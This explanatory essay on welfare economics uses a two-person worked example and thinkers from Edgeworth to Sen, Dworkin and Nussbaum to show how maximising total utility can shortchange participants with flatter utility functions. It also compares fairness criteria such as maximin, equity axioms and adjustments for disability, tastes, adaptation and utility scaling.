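# Total welfare and fairness: why maximising the sum can shortchange low-utility participants, and what fairness objectives choose instead

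## Utility, surplus and the efficient outcomes

Total-welfare maximisation is the rule that a group should choose the available outcome with the largest sum of individual utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how well off they are. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces the rule to Jeremy Bentham in the 1780s and describes how utilitarian economists such as Edgeworth, Marshall and Pigou later built welfare economics around it. The rule is appealing because, for a group of fixed size, the largest total is also the highest average. Critics object that whoever turns resources into utility at the highest rate tends to receive most, because they add most to the total, while somebody who gets less out of each unit can end up with little or nothing. They have proposed objectives that also depend on how utility is spread, such as raising the lowest utility as far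 as possible (maximin) or maximising the product of everyone's utilities (Nash welfare).

The dispute is hard to follow partly because "efficient" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, an efficient use of resources yields the most in total. Economists usually mean the much weaker condition that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In *Fair Distribution*, a chapter of the 2003 book *Fair division and collective welfare*, Moulin calls the first idea sum-fitness and the second efficiency-fitness, and observes that the second usually restricts a planner far less. The economists' usage is safer because it leaves the word "total" free for the first idea.

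### Utility and surplus

A *utility function* gives a person's utility for each amount of a good they might receive. If Ana's utility from an amount x is 2√x, a quarter of a unit gives her a utility of 1 and a whole unit gives her 2. What utility measures depends on the problem. In Moulin's examples, it may be a child's pleasure from a slice of cake or a patient's chance of recovery on a given quantity of a drug. A doctor could estimate the chance of recovery, at least roughly, but Moulin concedes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that nobody can measure different people's tastes for cake or art on a common scale. Any rule that adds different people's utilities requires such a scale.

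*Marginal utility* is the extra utility from a little more of the good, or the slope of the utility function. Ana's is 1/√x, so it falls from 2 when she holds a quarter of a unit to 1 when she holds the whole unit. Falling marginal utility is plausible for cake, because the first bite is the most enjoyable. Moulin gives antibiotics as a case where it is not plausible, because one pill does no good but twenty may cure the patient.

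*Surplus* is what a participant gains from an arrangement, such as the benefit minus the payment. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives a version common in work on auctions and trade, in which an agent's utility is the value they place on the goods minus the price they pay. If a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and pays $60, the buyer's surplus is $40. If the seller would have accepted as little as $30, the seller's surplus is $30. The total surplus is $70 at any price between $30 and $100, because the price only determines how the two split it.

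### One unit, two people

Now suppose Ana shares one unit of a divisible good with Ben, whose utility from an amount y is √y. (An exercise in Moulin uses the same two functions, with $100 to divide.) For any given amount, Ana's utility and marginal utility are both twice Ben's. The *feasible set* contains every outcome that a planner could bring about, which here means every pair of non-negative amounts that add up to one or less. It includes giving each person half, or giving each 0.4 and wasting the rest, but not giving each 0.8.

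One outcome is *Pareto superior* to another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible outcome is Pareto superior to it. The division with 0.4 each is not Pareto efficient, since the planner could give the leftover 0.2 to either person without making the other worse off.

Every division that uses the whole unit is efficient. If Ana has x and Ben has 1 − x, any change that makes Ana better off must give her more than x, because her utility rises only with the amount she holds. That leaves less than 1 − x for Ben, whose utility also rises with his amount, so he is worse off. The same argument works with the names exchanged. The efficient divisions therefore range from giving Ben everything to giving Ana everything.

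With more than one good, efficiency can rule out many allocations. In Moulin's example, Jones and Smith mix cocktails from the same two liquors, A and B, in different proportions. Jones wants one part of A to two parts of B, with utility equal to the smaller of 2a and b, where a and b are the quantities of A and B. Smith wants the reverse. There are 12 units of each liquor. If they split both evenly, each has a utility of 6. If Jones takes 4 of A and 8 of B, leaving Smith 8 of A and 4 of B, each has a utility of 8. The even split is inefficient because a swap helps both of them. Ana and Ben can't make such a swap because they are dividing a single good that both always want more of, so any gain for one comes out of the other's share.

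The *Pareto frontier* is the set of utility combinations that the efficient outcomes produce. For Ana and Ben it takes two steps to find. First, turn the utility functions around, to see how much of the good each level of utility requires: if Ana's utility is u_A, she must hold u_A²/4, and if Ben's is u_B, he must hold u_B². Second, an efficient division uses the whole unit, so these two amounts add up to one:

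u_A²/4 + u_B² = 1

On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, this is a quarter of an ellipse, running from (0, 1), where Ben has everything, to (2, 0), where Ana has everything.

| Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Ben's loss per unit of utility Ana gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
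| 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no upper limit |

The last column gives the steepness of the frontier at each point, which is how much utility Ben loses per unit Ana gains. If the planner moves a tiny amount ε of the good from Ben to Ana, Ana gains ε times her marginal utility, or ε/√x, and Ben loses ε times his, or ε/(2√(1 − x)). Dividing Ben's loss by Ana's gain gives √x/(2√(1 − x)). This ratio is 0.5 when each holds half the good and rises to 1.5 when Ana holds nine-tenths.

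Because marginal utility falls for both of them, each further sliver that moves from Ben to Ana adds less to her utility and takes more from his. In the bicycle sale, a dollar off the price always moves exactly one dollar of surplus from seller to buyer, so the frontier is straight rather than curved.

These rates describe which exchanges are possible, not whether they are worth making. They also depend on the units. If we recorded Ana's utility on a scale ten times finer, as 20√x, every finite number in the last column would shrink to a tenth of its size, but the efficient divisions would stay the same. Endriss points out that Pareto efficiency requires only a ranking from each person, without comparing utilities between people or knowing how strongly anyone prefers one thing to another.

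### What efficiency leaves open

Because efficiency relies on so little information, it doesn't rule out very unequal outcomes. Giving the whole unit to either Ana or Ben is efficient, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. Endriss notes that this holds for any good and any recipient who always wants more. Moulin calls efficiency "orthogonal" to distributive concerns and describes the outcome in which one person gets everything as the most unfair of all.

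Economists nonetheless relied on efficiency almost alone for several decades. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. By Sen's account, the "new welfare economics" that followed from the 1940s used the Pareto comparison as its only basic test of social improvement. Sen objects that this test ignores the conflicts of interest involved in distribution. Most public policies hurt some groups and benefit others, so the Pareto principle can seldom settle whether a policy is an improvement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. In the case of Ana and Ben, the principle cannot rank any two rows of the table.

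A planner needs a further criterion to choose between efficient outcomes. This is usually a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns a list of individual utilities into a single score. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Its general form is W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x now stands for a whole state of society and Uᵢ(x) for person i's utility in that state.

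The ranking of allocations depends on the choice of W. Endriss compares an allocation that gives two people utilities of 101 and 0 with one that gives them 50 each. If W is the sum of utilities, the scores are 101 and 100, so the unequal allocation ranks higher. If W is the lowest utility, the scores are 0 and 50, and the equal allocation does.

Moulin sets out two basic requirements for such a function. The score should go up whenever one person's utility goes up and everyone else's stays the same, which ensures that the best outcome is on the Pareto frontier. The score should also stay the same when two people swap utilities, so 1.6 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben should score the same as 0.6 for Ana and 1.6 for Ben. The sum meets both requirements. A planner who maximises it gives a unit of Ben's utility the same weight as a unit of Ana's, so if Ben does badly, the reason must lie in the utility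 functions and in what the good can do for each of them.

### Two different conflicts over equality

People who argue against an equal outcome often call it inefficient. Sometimes it is, and sometimes they mean only that the total utility could be larger. Two-person diagrams in Moulin help to distinguish these claims. Each axis measures one person's utility, and a 45-degree line marks the outcomes in which the two utilities are equal. In the first diagram, the line reaches a point on the Pareto frontier, so an outcome can be both equal and efficient. In the second, the best equal outcome is inefficient because it lies below the frontier, and another feasible outcome is better for both people, though one gains more than the other.

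A similar conflict arises if Ben can use no more than a tenth of the unit, so that his utility stops rising at about 0.32. To hold Ana at the same level, the planner must limit her to a fortieth of the unit and throw away seven-eighths. Giving her the discarded part would raise her utility to 1.90 without lowering Ben's.

Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection to egalitarianism concerns cases like this. The objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that an egalitarian has to see something good in bringing Ana down to Ben's level, even while agreeing that doing so would be wrong all things considered. This is hard to answer, and anyone who accepts the Pareto principle will let Ana have the rest.

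With Ben's original function restored, the two utilities are equal when Ana gets 0.2 of the unit and Ben gets 0.8, which gives each of them a utility of 0.89. Equal shares of the good would give Ana twice Ben's utility. The equal-utility outcome lies on the frontier and wastes nothing, but its total utility is about 1.79, compared with about 2.12 when each gets half the good.

Equality and the total conflict here, and efficiency cannot decide between the two divisions because both are efficient. Moving from the first to the second gives Ana 0.52 more utility and takes 0.19 away from Ben. Anyone defending the move must claim that her gain outweighs his loss, which requires weighing one person against another. We can object to throwing away seven-eighths of the good without making that comparison. Equality and the total do not always conflict. At a price of $65, the buyer and the seller of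 the bicycle each have a surplus of $35, and their total is still $70.

Ana and Ben face an unavoidable trade-off, and the frontier alone doesn't determine which point a planner should choose. How does Ben fare if the planner always chooses the point with the largest total welfare?

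## Why adding up utilities favours participants with high utility functions

Ben gets a fifth of the unit. Suppose the planner starts from equal shares and moves a sliver of the good from Ben to Ana. With half a unit each, Ana's marginal utility is about 1.41 and Ben's about 0.71, so she gains twice as much as he loses and the total rises. The planner should go on moving slivers for as long as Ana gains more than Ben loses. Her marginal utility falls as her share grows and his rises as his share shrinks, so the planner stops when the two are equal:

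1/√x = 1/(2√(1 − x))

Cross-multiplying gives 2√(1 − x) = √x, and squaring both sides gives 4(1 − x) = x, so x = 0.8. Ana receives 0.8 of the unit and has a utility of 1.789. Ben receives 0.2 and has a utility of 0.447. Their total utility is 2.236, compared with 2.121 if they shared the good equally. This is the point on the Pareto frontier where Ben loses one unit of utility for each unit Ana gains.

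The same reasoning works for any number of people whose marginal utility falls as their share grows. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls the result "utilitarian equality", because the planner equalises everyone's marginal utility. People's shares and total utilities can still be very unequal. With equal shares, Ben would have half of Ana's utility. Maximising the total gives him only a quarter as much of the good as Ana, which reduces his utility to a quarter of hers.

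Ben can even end up with nothing. Suppose the utility functions are straight lines, 2x for Ana and x for Ben. Their marginal utilities are then always 2 and 1, so moving any amount from Ben to Ana raises the total, and the planner gives her everything. The same would happen if Ana's function were 1.01x, since any difference in slope is enough. It can also happen with curved functions. Ana's marginal utility from 2√x is still 1 when she holds the whole unit. If Ben's function started with a slope of 0.9 and flattened from there, his first sliver would add less to the total than her last one. In the main example he gets something only because √y is extremely steep near zero.

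Ana's share depends on how much the functions differ. If hers is k√x and Ben's is √y, equalising the slopes gives her k² times as much as him. She gets four times as much when k is 2 and a hundred times when k is 10, which leaves Ben less than 1% of the unit. *Income Anonymity* (2023) reports the same pattern in its own model, where maximising total welfare gives nearly everything to one of two people when they differ greatly in how well they turn consumption into utility.

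### Edgeworth's calculation

The economist Francis Edgeworth worked out this rule in his 1879 article *The Hedonical Calculus* and accepted what followed from it. He asked how to distribute "means", chiefly wealth, to produce the greatest possible happiness. He would first give everyone just enough to reach the point where life holds neither net pleasure nor net pain, then hand out the rest in small increments. The first increment goes to a person with the highest capacity for pleasure. The second goes to someone else of the same capacity, because another increment would please the first person less. People with less capacity for pleasure must wait until those with the most have so much that a further increment would do more good elsewhere.

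People with equal capacity therefore receive equal amounts, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means". Edgeworth added the words "and more pleasure" when he reprinted the article two years later in *Mathematical Psychics*. In the book's introduction, he writes that utilitarianism does not imply equality. If some classes of beings feel more pleasure and less pain than others in similar circumstances, a utilitarian has no reason to presume that equal circumstances are best.

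Edgeworth's view of who had the higher capacity had much weaker support. He thought that capacity for pleasure rose with evolution, partly because those most apt to enjoy the "higher pleasures" would tend to be the most capable of happiness. William Thompson had earlier attributed such differences to education, but Edgeworth dismissed this by appealing to what was "known about heredity". He also admitted that some of his applications relied on supposed rather than established differences in capacity. The calculation does not depend on these claims, because it works the same way whoever has the steeper utility function.

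### The argument step by step

What Edgeworth offered as a result about happiness, critics use as an objection to maximising it. The objection runs as follows.

1. The utilities of different people are comparable, so a planner can tell whether Ana gains more from an amount of the good than Ben loses by giving it up.
2. The planner chooses the division with the largest unweighted sum of utilities.
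3. People differ in how much extra utility they get from the same extra amount.
4. So the person with the steeper utility function receives more, and may receive everything.
5. An unequal share that has no other ground is unfair to the person who gets less.
6. So the planner's choice is unfair to the person with the flatter function.

Step 4 follows mathematically from the first three steps if marginal utility falls or the utility functions are straight lines. Step 3 is a factual claim. The moral claims are step 5 and the view behind step 2 that a planner ought to choose in this way. The words "no other ground" in step 5 exclude cases where Ana produced the good herself or Ben has already had his turn. In the example, Ana and Ben differ only in their utility functions.

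Many economists reject comparing utilities between people, although Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends it on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. A planner who does compare utilities can also give a participant a high utility function through the choice of measure. Edgeworth proposed counting just-perceivable increments of pleasure as equal, whoever feels them. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, illustrates a problem with this kind of counting, using an example by Luce and Raiffa in which two voters disagree about which of two candidates to elect. One voter can rank 98 other candidates between the two, while the other cares about a single issue and sorts all the candidates into those for it and those against. If the planner counts the steps each voter can discern, the first wins by 99 to 1. But we have no reason to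 believe that the first voter feels more strongly, since he may only draw finer distinctions.

A defender of the sum could avoid the objection by scaling utility so that, by definition, whoever has the stronger moral claim to the good has the higher marginal utility. Sen discusses this move and remarks that it meets little resistance because it has so little content. On such a scale, maximising the sum only means satisfying the strongest claims, which leaves open whose claims those are. The argument depends on utility being a fact about Ana and Ben that the planner could find out before deciding what is fair.

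Utilitarians will usually resist the fifth step, because the planner gives Ana's and Ben's utility the same weight and so in one sense treats them equally. Richard Hare and John Harsanyi both defended maximising the sum as what follows from giving equal weight to equal interests. Sen replies that this phrase could mean two things. The planner could give equal weight to each person's next unit of gain, which leads to equal marginal utilities, or serve each person's interests equally well overall, which leads to equal total utilities. One division would do both if everybody had the same utility function, but Ana and Ben have different functions, so the planner has to choose. The idea of equal weight doesn't determine which to choose, so it can't by itself show that a fifth of the unit is fair to Ben.

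People who accept step 5 may still disagree about whether Ben has too little utility or too little of the good. *Income Anonymity* attributes the second view to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom an equitable division of income is best regardless of how well each person turns it into utility. Both views count against giving Ben a fifth of the unit, but they can lead to different divisions when the planner favours the worse-off person.

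### Slope and level

A planner who maximises the sum considers only how much difference the good would make to each person, not how well off they are. In each row of the table below, the planner maximises the sum, Ana's function is 2√x, and Ben's utility is lower than Ana's at any given positive amount of the good.

| Ben's utility function | Ben's slope compared with Ana's | Ben's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
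|---|---|---|---|---|
| √y | half | 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 2√y − 1 | the same | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 4√y − 3 | twice | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

In the middle row, Ben's utility function is Ana's minus a constant. He might, for example, have a permanent ache that lowers his utility by one unit and that the good doesn't relieve. The constant doesn't affect the slope, so the planner splits the good equally and doesn't compensate Ben for the ache.

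In the bottom row, Ben starts from a far lower point but benefits twice as much from the good as Ana does. The good might be a painkiller, with Ben in severe pain and Ana in mild discomfort. Ben now gets four-fifths of the unit. Someone who cares about utility levels might object only that Ben is still worse off than Ana, while someone who wants equal resources would have to object that Ana gets less than Ben.

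The sum therefore favours a person with a steep utility function, and a high function need not be steep, so "high utility function" is a slightly misleading description of that person. Edgeworth comes close to this point with an analogy about fuel. He defines one engine as more efficient than another if it yields more total energy from any equal quantity of fuel, and asks whether a planner who wants as much energy as possible should give the more efficient engines more fuel always or only in some cases. The answer is only in some cases, since Ana is the more efficient engine in every row of the table but gets the larger share only in the first.

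*The Hedonical Calculus* defines a person of greater capacity for happiness as one who gets more pleasure from any given amount of means and also more from each further increment. Edgeworth saw that these two advantages might not go together. People devoted to affection and virtue might be happier on a bare minimum than sensual people could be on any amount, while sensual people got more pleasure from every increment above that minimum. In that case, he writes, the first advantage would matter mainly to the theory of population and the second to the distribution of means, so the sensual people would get the money.

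When a good is indivisible, the gain from receiving it takes the place of the slope. Moulin imagines five people in an office who must choose one of six programmes of background music. Three of the programmes please two people each, and the other three please three people each. No programme pleases both person 1 and person 5. If everyone had a utility of 10 with music they liked and 1 otherwise, any programme that pleased three people would give the largest total.

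Moulin then lets the utilities differ between people. With the right music, person 1 has a utility of 10, persons 2 and 3 have 6, person 4 has 5 and person 5 has 3. With the wrong music, persons 1 and 5 have 0 and the others have 1. The highest total is now 18, from a programme that pleases only person 1 and either person 2 or person 3. No programme that pleases three people totals more than 16. Persons 1 and 5 are equally badly off with the wrong music, but person 1 gains more from the right music, so persons 4 and 5 both have to listen to music they dislike.

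### Does falling marginal utility protect the worse off?

Defenders of maximising the sum often reply that this already favours equality in practice. Bernard Williams gives the usual illustration in *freer than others* (London Review of Books), which is that the poorer someone is, the more difference an extra hundred pounds makes to them. If so, moving money from the rich to the poor raises the total, and the planner needs no separate concern for fairness.

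The reply is correct for people with identical functions. Suppose Ben's function were also 2√y, and that Ana held nine-tenths of the unit. Her marginal utility would be 1.05 and his 3.16, so the planner would transfer small amounts to him until each had half. Their utilities would then be equal too. Sen grants this but calls it "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the planner aims for equal marginal utilities, which produce equal utilities here only because the two people happen to be alike.

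Maximising the sum can produce an unequal split even when participants have identical utility functions, if marginal utility rises over some range. Suppose two people share one unit of a resource and each has the utility function x². An equal split gives a total of 0.5, while giving everything to either person gives a total of 1. Edgeworth noted that even equally capable people might receive unequal amounts in such cases.

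The reply can fail when people differ, as it does in the main example. Ana and Ben both have falling marginal utility, yet Ben still ends up with a fifth. The hundred-pound illustration compares a person who has little with a similar person who has a lot. It doesn't cover the case where the person with less also gets less out of each pound. At equal shares, Ana is already twice as well off as Ben, and her marginal utility is still twice his.

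The division that maximises total utility gives more than half the good to whoever has the steeper utility function when the good is split equally. If that person is Ana, moving a little of the good from Ben to her raises the total, and because marginal utility falls as a person receives more, the best division must give her more than half. Sen relies on this when he notes that maximising the sum gives a disadvantaged person less than half even if they are the less efficient producer of utility only at the point of equal division.

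Falling marginal utility limits the inequality. If Ana had 0.95 of the unit, a planner maximising the total would take some of it from her and give it to Ben, because her marginal utility would be about 1.03 and his 2.24. When people's holdings differ enormously and their utility functions differ only a little, maximising the total means redistributing a great deal to the poor. It helps someone much less when their disadvantage is a flat utility function.

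Edgeworth thought that scarcity would remove the problem. If having no means brings infinite pain, a planner maximising the sum will divide the total more evenly as it shrinks, and in a famine "the distribution even between unequals is equality". This depends on the shape of the utility functions near zero. The result doesn't hold for Ana and Ben, because the ratio of four to one stays the same however small the quantity. For food in a famine, Edgeworth's assumption is more plausible than the functions in their example.

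### Sen's example and the Weak Equity Axiom

The best-known case against maximising the sum of utilities is Sen's example of two people sharing a fixed income. Person A is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as person B, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian would give more of the income to B. This leaves A "doubly worse off", because A gets less utility from the same income and also receives less income.

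The general proof takes two lines. Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, lets one person's welfare be a fraction m of what the other's would be at the same income, with m between 0 and 1. Call the disadvantaged person i and the other j. The largest sum requires equal marginal welfare:

W′(j's income) = m × W′(i's income)

Since m is less than 1 (one half for Ben), marginal welfare on the curve W must be lower at j's income than at i's. Marginal welfare falls as income rises, so j must have the higher income.

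Harsanyi and others replied to the example, and Sen limits its scope in the 1979 lecture. Disabled people need not have lower marginal utility. A wheelchair or a carer may do a disabled person more good than the same money would do anyone else, as with Ben's painkiller, and maximising the sum then favours the disabled person. The objection applies to people who are worse off and also gain less from extra income at the relevant point, and such people may exist.

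Sen had earlier turned the complaint into a formal requirement, the Weak Equity Axiom, in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Ng (1982) quotes the original wording in *Beyond Pareto Optimality*. If person i has "a lower level of welfare than person j" whenever their incomes are the same, then when a planner divides a given total income among a group that includes them both, "the optimal solution must give i a higher level of income than j". The version in *Rawls versus Bentham* is weaker and requires only that i get no less than j.

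The three rows of the earlier table show how the two versions differ. When Ben's function is √y, maximising the sum breaks both. When it is 2√y − 1, the equal split satisfies the milder version but not the original, which requires the planner to compensate Ben for his ache. When it is 4√y − 3, the planner satisfies both, but only because Ben happens to benefit so much from the good.

Ng objects that the axiom depends on how well off people are but not on how much they would gain. In his example, extra income begins to harm person i before i has half of the total, so following the axiom makes both people worse off. Sen may have been assuming that more income always helps, so Ng adds a variant in which it does help i, but by an arbitrarily small amount. The criticism is strong, because if Ben's utility almost stopped rising once he had a tenth of the unit, even the milder axiom would give him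 at least half of it, and four-fifths of that half would do him almost no good while Ana went without it.

In the 1979 lecture, Sen accepts that the original axiom demands more than his argument needs, and credits James Griffin with a telling critique of it. Rejecting the sum requires only that being worse off counts for something, not that the worse-off person's claim always wins. A planner who gave some weight to Ben's low level and some to Ana's larger gains would choose a division between the extremes, and would no longer be maximising the sum. This weaker claim seems the better form of the objection, and Ng's case does not count against it.

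### Utility monsters and digital minds

Robert Nozick described an extreme case of step 4 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Its marginal utility stays above everyone else's however much it already has, so a planner who maximises the sum must give it everything, just as Ana gets everything when the functions are straight lines. Nozick thought no acceptable moral theory could require this.

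One reply is that the case is too strange to be good evidence. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can really imagine a life worth millions of times as much as an ordinary human one, which the monster would need for its gains to outweigh so many people's losses. If we can't imagine the gain, our sense that it couldn't justify the sacrifice may only reflect that failure. This is a fair point about the monster, but it doesn't help with Ben or Sen's disabled person, where one function is only twice as high as the other.

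*Negative Utility Monsters* (Richard Yetter Chappell, 2021) changes the starting point instead. Suppose the monster begins in immense suffering, which the resources other people give up would relieve. The gains and losses can be the same size as before, but now many people will think that the monster should have the resources. Chappell takes this as a reason to distrust the original objection. A critic of maximising the sum can draw the opposite lesson. The two cases differ in the monster's level of well-being, and if that difference changes the verdict, then levels matter morally, and a planner who looks only at gains and losses misses a morally relevant fact.

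In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that minds running on computers could become "super-beneficiaries", which derive well-being from resources far more efficiently than humans can. Such a mind might run many times faster than a brain and so have more experience in each year. It might cost very little to sustain, or its designers might give it pleasures more intense or longer-lasting than a human nervous system allows. It could also be copied. Copying adds participants without making any one utility function steeper, but a planner who counts only the total would still move resources away from humans towards whatever produces more utility per unit of resources.

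"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more utility from resources than humans do, might compromise with little loss to either side. It compares giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If the digital minds' utility is proportional to what they receive, the third option achieves about 99.99% of the largest possible total. Humans might also find it nearly as good as having everything, if the economy had grown so much that 0.01% of it made them rich and additional wealth added little to their utility. A strict maximiser would still reject the compromise if the digital minds could get more utility than humans from the last 0.01%, because giving it to them would increase the total.

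## What makes a participant's utility low

A planner who knows that Ben's utility is √y knows how much any share would benefit him, but not why it would benefit him only half as much as it would benefit Ana. Ben might be ill. He might enjoy only expensive things, or be so used to hardship that he no longer hopes for much. Or he might be exactly like Ana, but with his utility recorded in a larger unit. A planner who maximises the sum gives him a fifth of the good in every case, but whether that is unfair depends a lot on the reason his utility is low.

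### Illness and disability

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, discusses "bad converters", people who need more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare. Someone with kidney failure might need twice the ordinary ration because half of it goes to dialysis. The patient isn't to blame for this, so a planner can't use the patient's choices to justify a smaller share. A common reply is that bringing such patients up to everyone else's level would take too much from the rest of society. Cohen allows that this may be right, but says it isn't an argument from equality, because keeping the total high by giving the patient less doesn't distribute anything more equally.

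How the sum treats Ben depends on the form his illness takes. Suppose he gets nothing from the good without a treatment that uses up a third of the unit, but after the treatment he benefits from the rest of his share just as Ana would. His utility is then 2√(y − 1/3) for any share y above a third. Giving him two-thirds of the unit, twice as much as Ana, maximises the total and leaves each of them with a utility of 1.15. This is the case of Cohen's kidney patient, in which a planner who maximises the sum chooses the same division as an egalitarian would.

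If the treatment instead takes 0.6 of the unit, the highest total the planner can reach while treating Ben is 1.79. Giving the whole unit to Ana yields 2, so Ben gets nothing. The planner provides the full treatment if it takes less than half the unit, and gives Ben nothing if it takes more. Patients whose illnesses are expensive to treat therefore have a stronger complaint against maximising the sum than disabled people in general.

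### Expensive and modest tastes

John Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Suppose Ben's utility function is only √y because he is like the second person. A planner who wanted equal utilities would have to give him 0.8 of the unit and Ana 0.2. Many people would accept that division if Ben were ill but think it unfair to Ana if the reason is his expensive tastes.

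Ronald Dworkin (1981) observes in *What Is Equality?* that people with equal incomes will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives, so an egalitarian has to decide which kind of equality matters. In one of his examples, retold in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 88*, a rich man is dividing his estate among his children: one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, one who wants a costly political career, a poet who needs little, and a sculptor who works in expensive materials. If the father aims for equal satisfaction, the playboy gets more than the poet because he is harder to please. Dworkin proposed equalising resources instead. He counted blindness as a lack of resources, which calls for compensation, and the playboy's tastes as preferences, which do not.

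On this view, if Ben has expensive tastes, he should get half the good, but being less happy doesn't entitle him to more.

Cohen thinks Dworkin draws the line in the wrong place, and argues that egalitarians should distinguish disadvantages that come from choice from those that come from luck. He describes a shopper who buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. Making other people pay for such easily avoidable waste would exploit them. But some people have expensive tastes through no fault of their own, and if the planner equalises resources, they are worse off through bad luck. Many cases fall between these two. For instance, it is hard to say whether grumpy people are responsible for being difficult to cheer up.

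According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later came to hold that even a chosen expensive taste can deserve compensation if it rests on a judgement about what is valuable, since nobody can reasonably expect people not to develop such tastes. The sculptor would qualify if he works in marble because he thinks it makes better art. This seems right about the sculptor, but it makes the test much harder to apply, because many wine drinkers also think their wine is worth it.

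Maximising the sum avoids subsidising Ben's expensive tastes, which seems like an advantage, but it also favours people with strong tastes over people with weak ones. Moulin imagines people who share a radio and differ in how much they enjoy their favourite station. If three fans of one station get a utility of 10 each from it and twenty fans of another get 1 each, a planner who maximises the sum plays the first station all day.

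Moulin also separates tastes from needs, using the example of where to put a public facility along a road. Building it where the median resident lives minimises the total distance, but may leave an isolated household far away. Moulin finds this acceptable for a swimming pool, because people who live far from everyone else have chosen to do so. For a post office or a police station, which people need, he sees more appeal in the midpoint, even when the distances between households are the same. The midpoint keeps the longest journey as short as possible.

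### Adaptation to hardship

People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have. Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that utility is a poor guide to how they are faring, because someone who has learned to take pleasure in small things may report being content while going hungry. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to compare their lives with what was possible.

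Adaptation is a problem for equalising utilities as well as for maximising the sum. Suppose Ben has adapted so well that his utility is √y + 1. The extra 1 doesn't change the slope, so a planner who maximises the sum still gives him 0.2. A planner who wants equal utilities would have given him 0.8 before he adapted, but now gives him 0.36 and Ana 0.64, which puts both at 1.6. Ben has lost more than half his share under this planner by making the best of a bad situation. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that planners should consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly or move about freely, and not only how satisfied they are.

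Critics doubt that people who have adapted are misjudging their lives. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, objects to dismissing disabled people's positive accounts of their lives as misjudgments, because this assumes that disability makes a life worse. Uma Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, discusses veiled women in Old Delhi who were well aware of the drawbacks of veiling and accepted it partly because it gave them standing in their community.

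These two criticisms have different consequences for Ben. If Barnes's point applies to him, his utility really is 1.6, and the egalitarian planner has made no mistake. If he is more like Narayan's women, he knows he would gain from a larger share but has settled for less because he sees no way to get it. The planner has then mistaken resignation for a flat utility function, and a better measure might show that his utility rises as steeply as Ana's. Nussbaum's villagers changed their minds once they had more information, which is some evidence that they had misjudged their situation, but we can't assume the same of everyone who is content with little.

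### A difference that exists only in the units

In the cases so far, Ben really does get less out of the good than Ana. The remaining possibility is that he gets no less than she does and the numbers are misleading.

Economists often construct utility functions from choices between gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose Ben is indifferent between a quarter of the unit for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing. If we assign 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting everything, the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average, so the quarter must also be worth 0.5. If his choices for every other amount follow the same pattern, his utility from an amount y is √y.

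We could have assigned 0 and 4, or −3 and 1, instead of 0 and 1, and still represented the same choices. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the general rule that if a function u represents someone's choices between gambles by its average value, so does a + bu for any constant a and any positive b. The choices therefore don't determine the function's zero, which depends on a, or its unit, which depends on b.

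Ana's function assigns 1 to a quarter of the good and 2 to all of it, so she is also indifferent between the quarter and the coin toss. She and Ben would make the same choice between any two gambles over their own shares. If the planner learned their utilities only from such choices, we can't infer anything about Ana from the 2 in her function.

The scale of Ben's utility function affects who gets more of the good, even though it doesn't change his preferences. If his function is multiplied by 4, the planner must set 1/√x equal to 2/√(1 − x). The solution is x = 0.2, so the shares are reversed and Ben now gets 0.8.

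| Ben's utility as recorded | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| √y | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2√y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4√y | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The choice of zero point matters less, because adding 100 to Ben's utility function would not change any of the three divisions. The choice would matter to a planner who wanted to help whoever had the lower utility.

In 1871, William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that if the ratio were the same in all directions, we could never discover the difference. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens its history of the subject with this passage.

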